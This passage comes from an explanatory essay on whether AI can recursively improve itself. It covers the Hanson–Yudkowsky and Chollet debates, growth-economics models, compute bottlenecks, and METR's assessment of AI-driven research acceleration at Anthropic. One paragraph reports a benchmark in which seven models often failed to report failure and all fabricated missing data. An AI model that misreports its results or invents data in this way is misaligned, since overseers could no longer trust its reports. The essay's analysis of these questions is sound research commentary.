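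In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls it nonsense that an AI will start producing better and better AIs by itself. He says the AI would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. A-Evolve-Training improved a training recipe and AlphaEvolve simplified some chip circuits, but none of the systems in these experiments did everything on his list. The list is too strict as a definition of self-improvement, though, because people have improved themselves for thousands of years without changing their biological hardware.

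### Who checks the improvements

Chen and colleagues sort 1,250 papers on these systems by who confirms that a change is an improvement. In nearly all of them, an automatic signal guides the system while people audit the results and decide what to use. Fully closed loops, in which no person reviews the changes, are rare, and closed loops that also change their own standard of success are rarer still. The survey covers only published work, so it may miss the most advanced systems inside AI companies. These companies publish their own measures of how much AI speeds up their research.

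The systems that work without human judgement mostly do tasks that a machine can mark. *MetaRSI / RSI2* counts 45 self-improving systems, 69% of which improve against a signal such as software tests, an answer key or a numerical target. Chen and colleagues rank a proof checker as the most reliable signal, followed by running a program against tests, a model acting as a judge, and a model's confidence in its own answer. Self-improvement tends to be stronger where the signal is more reliable, although they describe this as a pattern they noticed, not a measured law.

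In one experiment, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount they changed between rounds fell by 55%, and they were mostly rewording. A single outside check in the third round was enough to get them making substantive changes again. A model that judges its own answers tends to approve the mistakes it is most confident about, so repeated self-review tends to miss the same errors.

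A reliable signal doesn't guarantee steady progress either. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained on programming tasks, with a trustworthy automatic test checking its work. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Standard techniques for keeping the model close to its earlier state didn't prevent the collapse.

Scientific research is harder to mark than code, and AI agents do noticeably worse at it. In one test that Chen and colleagues describe, programming agents carried out whole research projects and wrote them up. An automatic reviewer that read only the papers rated the best agent's work as equal to an average human submission to a leading AI conference. Reviewers who also looked at the code and data, and human reviewers who checked the assessments, found this rating too favourable.

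Another benchmark put seven models in situations where the only honest response was to report failure, and they failed to do so 34.2% of the time. When the data they needed were missing, all seven made some up, and they differed only in whether they admitted it. A self-improving system that learned from such reports would be learning from made-up results.

None of this makes AI different in kind from people. Scientists also pursue misleading measures and become attached to their own theories, and they depend on experiments and critics to correct them. An AI that can't tell which of its changes are improvements gains little from editing itself a thousand times faster. This limit is far weaker where a machine can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. There, an AI could get far ahead of people before anyone had to judge its work.

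Choosing what to work on is harder to automate than checking an answer. Researchers gave twelve leading models 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already scored for soundness, and the models were consistently too optimistic about them. The models' judgments could be compared with the reviewers' scores, but there is no such reference for deciding whether a question is still worth asking. A system can therefore keep getting better at answering a question that no longer matters, with no sign of the problem in its scores. Chen and colleagues think researchers could already test for this by giving a system an out-of-date goal and seeing whether it notices, but they found no such test in the papers they surveyed.

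## The history and economics of human self-improvement

Most experiments on self-improving AI ran for only a few rounds, but people have built on their own discoveries for thousands of years. That history is the best evidence about the growth law, because it covers many rounds and economists have measured parts of it. It is much weaker evidence about redesigning the core, since everyone involved had much the same brain.

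### Is civilisation already doing it?

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, expected the AI revolution to be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He thought many people would invent and improve things over decades or centuries, and each invention would make others possible, much as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

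Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed Doug Engelbart, an engineer who tried to speed up this process on purpose. In the 1960s, he set out to have his laboratory use each new computer tool to build the next. His team produced the mouse and early versions of much modern software, but the ideas spread to other companies, and the laboratory never got far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson asked why a set of AI tools that improved one another should do any better.

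Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's engineers finished with the same brains they had started with. Writing and science changed history, but he thought their effect on the brain was shallow. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating beliefs from evidence, did not start thinking that way as a result. He argued that an AI that rewrote its own thinking would add a feedback loop new to history, so extrapolating the old trends was pointless. Hanson replied that growth through one channel had often opened up other channels before. Whether a change counts as new or as another case of a familiar one depends on how abstractly it is described.

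François Chollet took Hanson's side of the argument further in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In a summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet said that human intelligence lies mostly in our civilisation, which has long been improving itself. He added that better brains would not change this process qualitatively, because our surroundings hold us back more than our brains do.

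Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He imagined speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold while leaving them ordinary computers for their experiments. He guessed that progress might become 50 times faster rather than 1,000 times, but he could not believe that its speed would stay the same. The reasoning seems right, whatever the exact speedup, and it counts against Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

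His other main example was AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. This shows that one system can overtake a civilisation's work on a problem. But a computer can play millions of games of Go and score each one instantly, whereas an experiment on a large AI model takes a lot of computing power and can give misleading results.

They also disagreed about the historical record. Chollet said that self-improving systems make linear progress in practice, and Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world economic output refutes this. But Chollet was thinking of scientific understanding rather than economic output. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science has not sped up, though he blamed bureaucracy for this.

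The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in 2021. He doubted that a person with an IQ of 300 would know how to produce one with an IQ of 350, but he thought recursive self-improvement made sense for civilisation as a whole. One of his examples was the change from Roman to Arabic numerals, which let ordinary people do multiplication that had once been difficult. Without any improvement in their brains, people could do more, including more of the work that leads to further inventions.

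In the blog post *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, the programmer cowtrix objects that Chiang's step of 50 IQ points is unfairly large. Someone with an IQ of 300 might be able to produce someone with an IQ of 301, and fifty such steps would add up to the same gain. That works only if the steps don't keep shrinking, which Good's original argument didn't establish either. Cowtrix makes a better point about computing power. Nobody can attach a second brain to their own, but engineers can often improve an AI by giving it more computation, without understanding how it works.

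The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the historical view to AI's effects in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did when factories took decades to rearrange their work around electric motors. They also point out that people today can do far more than prehistoric people could, though human biology has changed little. Genewein and colleagues describe the possibility that AI is a normal technology in this sense, with effects that are profound but no larger than the internet's and that come slowly enough for societies to adapt.

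These writers are right that the loop through tools and knowledge exists and is powerful. But by the self-application test, it improves external resources without changing the design of the brain. Whether that matters depends on whether an unchanged brain slows the loop down.

### What each generation has to learn

Chollet noted that as knowledge grows, researchers spend longer in training and work in narrower fields. Yudkowsky agreed, but he thought the cause was specific to people. Each child has to start from nothing, because nobody can copy a parent's knowledge into a child's brain.

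The economist Benjamin Jones argues that as knowledge accumulates, inventors have more to learn before they can add to it. He calls this the burden of knowledge, and he tested it on records of American inventors. He predicted that over time inventors would start later, specialise more and work in larger teams, and he found all three. Inventors also specialised more and worked in larger teams in fields with more prior knowledge to absorb, but their age at first invention hardly differed between fields. This suggests that people cope with having more to learn in a field mostly by learning a narrower part of it, rather than by studying for longer.

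In a separate study of Nobel laureates and other great inventors, Jones found that the average age at which they made their discoveries rose by about six years over the twentieth century. They also began producing major ideas about eight years later, and didn't make up for this by being more productive later in life. A scientist who did important work from 31 to 60 instead of from 23 to 60 would have 29 productive years rather than 37, a loss of more than a fifth.

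Slower promotion or competition for research funds, among other things, could also have delayed scientists' careers. But the delay, together with the growth of teams and specialisation, fits the idea that scientists have to learn more and more with the same kind of brain. However, knowledge also becomes easier to learn. A schoolchild can now do algebra that once occupied the best mathematicians, because later mathematicians found better notation and explanations.

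AI models have a burden of this kind too, because a new model usually starts with random weights and has to learn everything again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. But every copy of a model shares what the first one learned, so AI would escape much of the burden. This reduces the effort of learning but does not by itself put any knowledge beyond people's reach.

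### A model of growth

A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 makes it possible to compare these effects. In one common form, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c \cdot L^{\lambda} \cdot A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $dA/dt$ is how fast it rises, $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $c$ is a scaling constant.

The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers helps. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only $2^{0.6} \approx 1.5$ times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes.

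The exponent $\phi$ (phi) measures how existing technology affects the next discovery. Better instruments and theories make discoveries easier and push $\phi$ up. If the easy discoveries come first, $\phi$ is lower and can even be negative. For any value below 1, each improvement of the same *percentage* takes more research than the last, even with better tools.

Suppose first that the number of researchers grows at a steady rate $n$, whatever happens to technology. If $\phi$ is below 1, technology settles into steady growth at the rate

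$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1 - \phi}$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, $\phi = 0.2$ and 4% more researchers each year, technology grows at 3% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology continues to improve, but its growth rate falls towards zero. The model fairly describes a civilisation that has to keep educating more scientists to maintain its rate of progress.

Now suppose that technology supplies the researchers, for example as AI systems, so that $L$ rises in proportion to $A$. The equation becomes $dA/dt = c \cdot A^{\lambda + \phi}$, and the result depends on whether $\lambda + \phi$ is more or less than 1. The table starts with $A = 1$ and uses $c = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.6$.

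| Time needed for | $\phi = 0.6$ (sum 1.2) | $\phi = 0.4$ (sum 1.0) | $\phi = 0.2$ (sum 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Second doubling | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Third doubling | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Tenth doubling | 0.19 | 0.69 | 2.59 |

In the first column, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and technology would become infinite after five time units if nothing intervened. In the last column, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. The first doublings in the two columns differ in length by less than a tenth of a time unit, so an observer who saw only the start could easily mistake one case for the other.

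*[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises Yudkowsky's claim in the 2008 debate as saying that a process capable of significant progress, turned on itself, should either flatline or explode, and is extremely unlikely to produce progress on a human scale. In this model, steady exponential growth requires the sum to be exactly 1. But with a sum of 0.8, shown in the last column, technology still reaches 32 times its starting level after five time units and 243 times after ten. A self-improving system could therefore slow down in percentage terms and still make enormous progress for a long time.

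### When human growth accelerated

Humans have probably already been through an accelerating phase. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer argued that for most of history, better technology meant more food, which led to more people rather than richer ones. A larger population had more inventors, who improved technology further. In his simplest version, $\lambda$ and $\phi$ are both 1 and the whole population counts as $L$, so the sum is well above 1 and the growth rate rises with the number of people.

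His estimates of world population roughly fit this pattern.

| Period | Population at the start | Population at the end | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 million | 170 million | 0.04% |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 170 million | 425 million | 0.06% |
| 1500 to 1900 | 425 million | 1.6 billion | 0.3% |
| 1900 to 1960 | 1.6 billion | 3 billion | 1.0% |

The fit is far from perfect. The population was much larger between AD 1 and 1500 than in the preceding ten thousand years, yet it grew only slightly faster. The early figures are also guesses. And a few separate jumps, such as the invention of farming, could produce much the same table as a smooth acceleration.

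Kremer also compared populations that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more inventions, the largest region should have advanced furthest before contact resumed. Around 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island, the smallest of these regions, had died out. Larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not be the only reason for this ranking.

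The acceleration ended in the twentieth century. As people grew richer, they had fewer children, and world population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s. Technology kept improving, but the improvements no longer made the number of potential inventors grow faster.

Under the growth-law test, then, an accelerating growth rate isn't enough to show a difference in kind. If Kremer is right, people with ordinary brains once achieved accelerating growth. AI could restart the same loop, with copies of a model taking the place of births. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) takes into account the strength of the feedback, the rising difficulty of further progress, and the delay between an improvement and the extra research it makes possible. In Kremer's history, that delay included the time a child took to grow up. A new copy of a model can start work at once, so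 the acceleration could happen far more quickly.

### Ideas that are harder to find

Five years before his essay, Chollet argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that any such acceleration would fail. He noted that the number of scientists grew roughly tenfold every fifty years during the twentieth century, yet physics made no more progress between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. He concluded that exponentially growing resources were only making up for exponentially growing difficulty.

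To illustrate this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random cost. Researchers entered one at a time, and each chose the most valuable set of discoveries that a fixed budget allowed. On average, the first researcher made contributions worth 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. He then supposed that a self-improving AI faced a similar decline. Each discovery would make it faster, but the discoveries would lose value so quickly that its total speedup would level off and its progress would eventually stall.

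The simulation only weakly supports that step. The value of contributions fell by 61% from the first researcher to the second, but by only 21% from the second to the third. If the decline had been exponential, the third researcher would have scored about 120. Chollet also assumed that a field contains a fixed set of discoveries, which made some kind of exhaustion inevitable. He acknowledged that he had no data, and that an AI might speed up for a while if there were enough large discoveries to make.

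Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues supplied much better data in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity in several industries by dividing the rate of improvement by the number of researchers working on it. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity fell by half about every 13 years. As Cunningham and colleagues put it, industries from farming to semiconductors need ever more research to keep growing at a stable rate.

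This is strong evidence that $\phi$ is below 1, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. When growth is steady, the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research equals $\lambda/(1-\phi)$. If this ratio is above 1, then $\lambda + \phi$ is also above 1, and technology would accelerate if it supplied its own research labour in proportion to its level.

For chips, research effort rose 18-fold over about four decades, or roughly 7% a year, while density doubled about every two years, or roughly 35% a year. The ratio of density growth to research growth is about 5. For the whole economy, research would have to grow by about 5% a year to offset its falling productivity. If technology improves by 1.5% a year, the ratio is about 0.3. The same formula therefore implies an explosion for chips and a slowdown for the whole economy, even though ideas became harder to find in both.

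The difference comes partly from the units. A chip with twice as many components is not twice as useful, so chip density exaggerates what the research achieved. Economic output includes haircuts and housing, which have little to do with how well people do research. To predict what a self-improving AI would do, researchers need to know how much extra research a given improvement in AI produces.

### Thorstad's objections

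The philosopher David Thorstad uses falling research productivity as one of several arguments in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* adds that he accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design things. He also says many of Bostrom's examples describe what rapid improvement would look like but give no evidence that it will happen.

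Both criticisms seem fair. The one about design ability weakens the conclusion that machines would surpass people in general, but it does less to weaken the case for the loop, because an AI that kept improving only at designing AI could still speed up its own development.

He also objects that progress may hit a bottleneck, which the *Summary* compares to the neck of a bottle limiting how fast liquid can leave. He points to physical and financial constraints too, such as the cost and energy needed to fit more transistors into the same space. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky says that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks, which is how the economy has kept growing. On physical limits, he says that a supernova isn't infinitely hot, but nobody could survive one by wearing a fireproof suit. That is a good answer to the claim that limits make AI harmless, but it doesn't show that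 AI would get around any particular bottleneck quickly.

Thorstad's most interesting objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than hardware. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, finds similar diminishing returns in chess. It also shows that if a machine improves itself at a speed proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time $T$ grows roughly like $T \log T$, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

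But a system's test scores can rise linearly while what it can do grows exponentially. If every ten points on a test allow an AI to do twice as much research, and its score rises by ten points a year, the amount of research it can do doubles every year. Thorstad is right that better hardware doesn't automatically bring equal gains in intelligence, but a linear trend in test scores isn't enough to show that the feedback is weak.

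### Limits from computing power

AI research needs computers to run experiments and researchers, human or AI, to think of them. If the two are good substitutes, a company with more researchers could make progress with fewer or better-chosen experiments. If they are complements, a shortage of computers would limit progress however many researchers the company had.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from data on AI companies. In their main model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, so recursive self-improvement could accelerate without more chips. In an alternative model, which accounts for experiments on the most advanced AI needing more computing power every year, they found almost no substitution. They had little data and the two models gave opposite results, so nobody yet knows whether a shortage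 of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion.

Better algorithms may also depend on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may therefore be worth little until a company has enough computing power to use them. In an extreme version of this, they suppose that an AI's capability is

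$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing power used for training. If $T$ stays at 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing.

A company with fixed hardware can still get more work from its computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between running AI researchers on less computing power and enabling them to do tasks that only people could do before. The tasks in its model are complements, so doing some of them with a thousandth of the computing power leaves the others as a bottleneck. Making the AI more capable reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. By design, the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can't show whether those shortages would stop self-improvement.

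Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of 1.5, investment in hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply to roughly tenfold growth a year. Only the algorithmic gains could come from software alone. If investment stopped growing, an AI would need to speed up algorithmic progress considerably to keep the total growing at the same rate.

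### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Because "recursive self-improvement" has many meanings, Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI could reach "self-sustaining acceleration", in which its progress keeps accelerating with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. This depends on how strongly AI progress feeds back into further progress, not on whether AI does all of the research, so even Ball's strong recursion would not guarantee it.

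They measure the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers:

1. How much a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves the efficiency of AI algorithms.
2. How much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms are more efficient.
3. How much a more capable AI adds to research effort.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. The first number is the same ratio as in the chip example. It is about 1 here, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year.

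For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Multiplying a model's training computation by 2.7 raises its score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. Progress would therefore sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

Nobody has measured the third number directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, since $1.09^{16} \approx 4$. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain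 itself. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa argues that the gain from coding agents is plausibly more than twofold. A twofold gain would be only about 4% a point.

Feedback below the threshold can still have a large effect. At 9% a point, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56. If outside inputs kept growing at a steady rate, feedback of that strength would eventually make algorithmic progress $1/(1 - 0.56) \approx 2.3$ times as fast as it would be with those inputs alone. This would be a large difference of degree, with no runaway growth.

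The conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Estimates of that rate vary widely, and the threshold changes with them if research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 6-fold | 9% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates as high as tenfold, at which a 9% gain would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the first number and raise the threshold again.

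The 9% is also an average, so it could hide a larger recent gain. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four. The average would still be about 9% a point, but the gain over the last four would be about 19% a point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect probably is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In a shorter note with the same title, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The evidence is therefore better read as not yet showing an acceleration than as showing that none is happening.

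An acceleration might also be short, because the parts of the work that an AI can't improve would soon limit its overall speed, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, in response to observers who say that AI agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

The acceleration might also be narrow. An AI could become extremely good at the well-defined tasks that make algorithms faster, while improving slowly at work that is hard to check. In that case, it might solve old problems in mathematics long before it had much effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration in everything at once.

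## Observations from inside AI laboratories

Outsiders can't easily tell how much AI already speeds up its own development, because AI companies keep their newest models private, along with most of their records of how they made them. In August 2026, Anthropic opened many of those records to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR's resulting study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is evidence mainly about the growth law and self-application. It can't show whether AI has gone beyond what people could do, because people and AI systems did the work together.

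### How METR studied Anthropic

METR had evaluated Anthropic's models before, with much less evidence. In September, for example, METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated the company's research.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic on a study from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen of the company's staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

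The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it could examine. METR saw internal test scores, the computing power used for training, the number of staff, how much code they produced and the cost of running AI agents. It also saw staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

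The scores covered models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. A company's newest models do much of the work on the next ones, so a study of only released models would miss the most recent part of the loop.

### Twice the earlier rate

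METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if a company's models gained 14 points a year before that date and 27 points in the year after it, the later rate would be 1.9 times as high.

METR's actual estimate is also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The estimate varies with the method, though, and overall, METR is more uncertain than the interval implies.

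| Basis of the estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, plausibly 1.3 or 3 |

METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it includes new models that the company had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Those models also help to distinguish a faster trend from a single jump. Anthropic had placed Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above that trend. According to Mowshowitz, the scores of the newer internal models don't fit a single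 jump followed by a return to the earlier trend, which the public models alone could suggest.

The drop to 1.4 when METR includes every developer is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Only the first explanation would necessarily make 1.9 too high, because part of the apparent progress would then be a correction of the old scores.

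A slow baseline period would also inflate the result, and METR thinks Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the example above, if the normal rate had been 17 points a year instead of 14, then 27 points would be only a 1.6-fold increase.

The index also provides little evidence about work that is hard to grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caveat that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not to "messy" ones. Models also score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's tests, which makes further progress harder to measure. However, METR says that AECI has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects, and that some growth rates have recently increased further.

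NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that members of METR's team disagreed with one another, but most of the staff on the project came to think that the rate had roughly doubled. They had considered a large acceleration unlikely because research usually brings diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on computing power. Mowshowitz says that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The fact that METR's staff changed their minds lends some support to the higher estimate, especially as they had seen evidence that the public has not. Still, the public figures are much better support for a probable speed-up than for a doubling.

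### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR says it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Computing power could still have contributed to progress. If a company multiplies its training computation by the same factor every year, that growth can explain steady progress, but not why progress became faster.

Without faster growth in training computation, the other sources of progress must have accelerated more than progress as a whole. Suppose that growth in computation accounted for half of the earlier progress and has continued at the same rate. For total progress to double, everything else, including better algorithms and data, must now contribute three times as much as before, since $0.5 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$.

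METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current increase in Anthropic's rate of progress, perhaps 80%. If the rate has doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, progress without that contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain, and thinks that other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Another possible cause is a change in the kind of model companies build. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures of AI capability and found it on three. On those three, the best fit was one trend for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several changes happened at once, including more reinforcement learning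 and more computation per answer, so Epoch can't attribute the acceleration to any one of them.

Reasoning models could explain some accelerations that might otherwise be credited to AI researchers. They explain METR's result less well, because Anthropic released its first one in February 2025, so METR's baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025, already includes several months of them. They could still explain part of the later acceleration if Anthropic needed time to learn how to train them well.

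METR also considered informal polls of Anthropic's staff. Those using the company's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and individual productivity gains don't translate directly into gains for the whole company.

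A 12-fold gain for individuals could be compatible with a doubling for the company. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole would take $0.45 + 0.55/12 \approx 0.5$ of the original time.

People also mean different things by productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict interpretation of the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for an earlier model. Under this interpretation, the company would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI tools but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. According to the post, a gain of that size is very unlikely. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people reported that AI tools made them about three times as fast but multiplied the value of their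 work by only 1.4 to 2.

Records of code avoid some of these problems. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that each contributor was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, and reached the estimate mentioned earlier of a more than twofold gain from coding agents. Suppose that research output is the square root of the amount of coding multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then gives $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times as much research. If the exponent on coding is a third instead of a half, the gain is $8^{1/3} = 2$. Both results assume that a line of AI-written code is as useful as a line was before, which is doubtful if the AI writes longer programs. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

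These sources all suggest a real gain from AI, but none measures how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A direct test would have some research teams work without AI for several months while similar teams kept using it. No company competing to build better models is likely to do that, so the 80% remains an informed guess.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and describe the missing material in general terms. That material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

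Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm the company commercially and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

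He relies on indirect evidence about whether people can learn Anthropic's new methods. If the methods were beyond human understanding, describing them would be of little use to researchers at other companies. Anthropic evidently expects that its competitors could learn from what it has found, but this evidence is not conclusive, because their researchers also have AI systems to help them.

The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public and private accounts had already differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had produced a large speed-up, but less than a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under a factor of two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR used figures from the private version to calculate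 that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter, so "about two" would have been a fairer description. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

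METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence when it reviewed the company's February risk report. It found that a small staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence that had appeared since.

The new study has weaknesses of its own. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. METR disclosed all of this itself, which makes the study more trustworthy, but readers still can't check the study's most important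 evidence.

### Who is doing the improving?

METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers mostly use it as an assistant, although they described "signs of life" that suggest it may soon contribute more by itself.

In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball writes that he sees weak rather than strong recursion in METR's findings. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify them, guided by goals that managers and executives have set.

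He also thinks METR's point about training computation leaves out a major expense, the computing power companies need to run their models. AI agents use it when they write code, design experiments and produce training data. Ball says every leading company has enormously increased this kind of computing since METR's baseline period. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind and David Holtz of OpenAI were also sceptical of the study. Ball reports that the sceptics objected, among other things, that the study lacked rigour and that spending on computing power was growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

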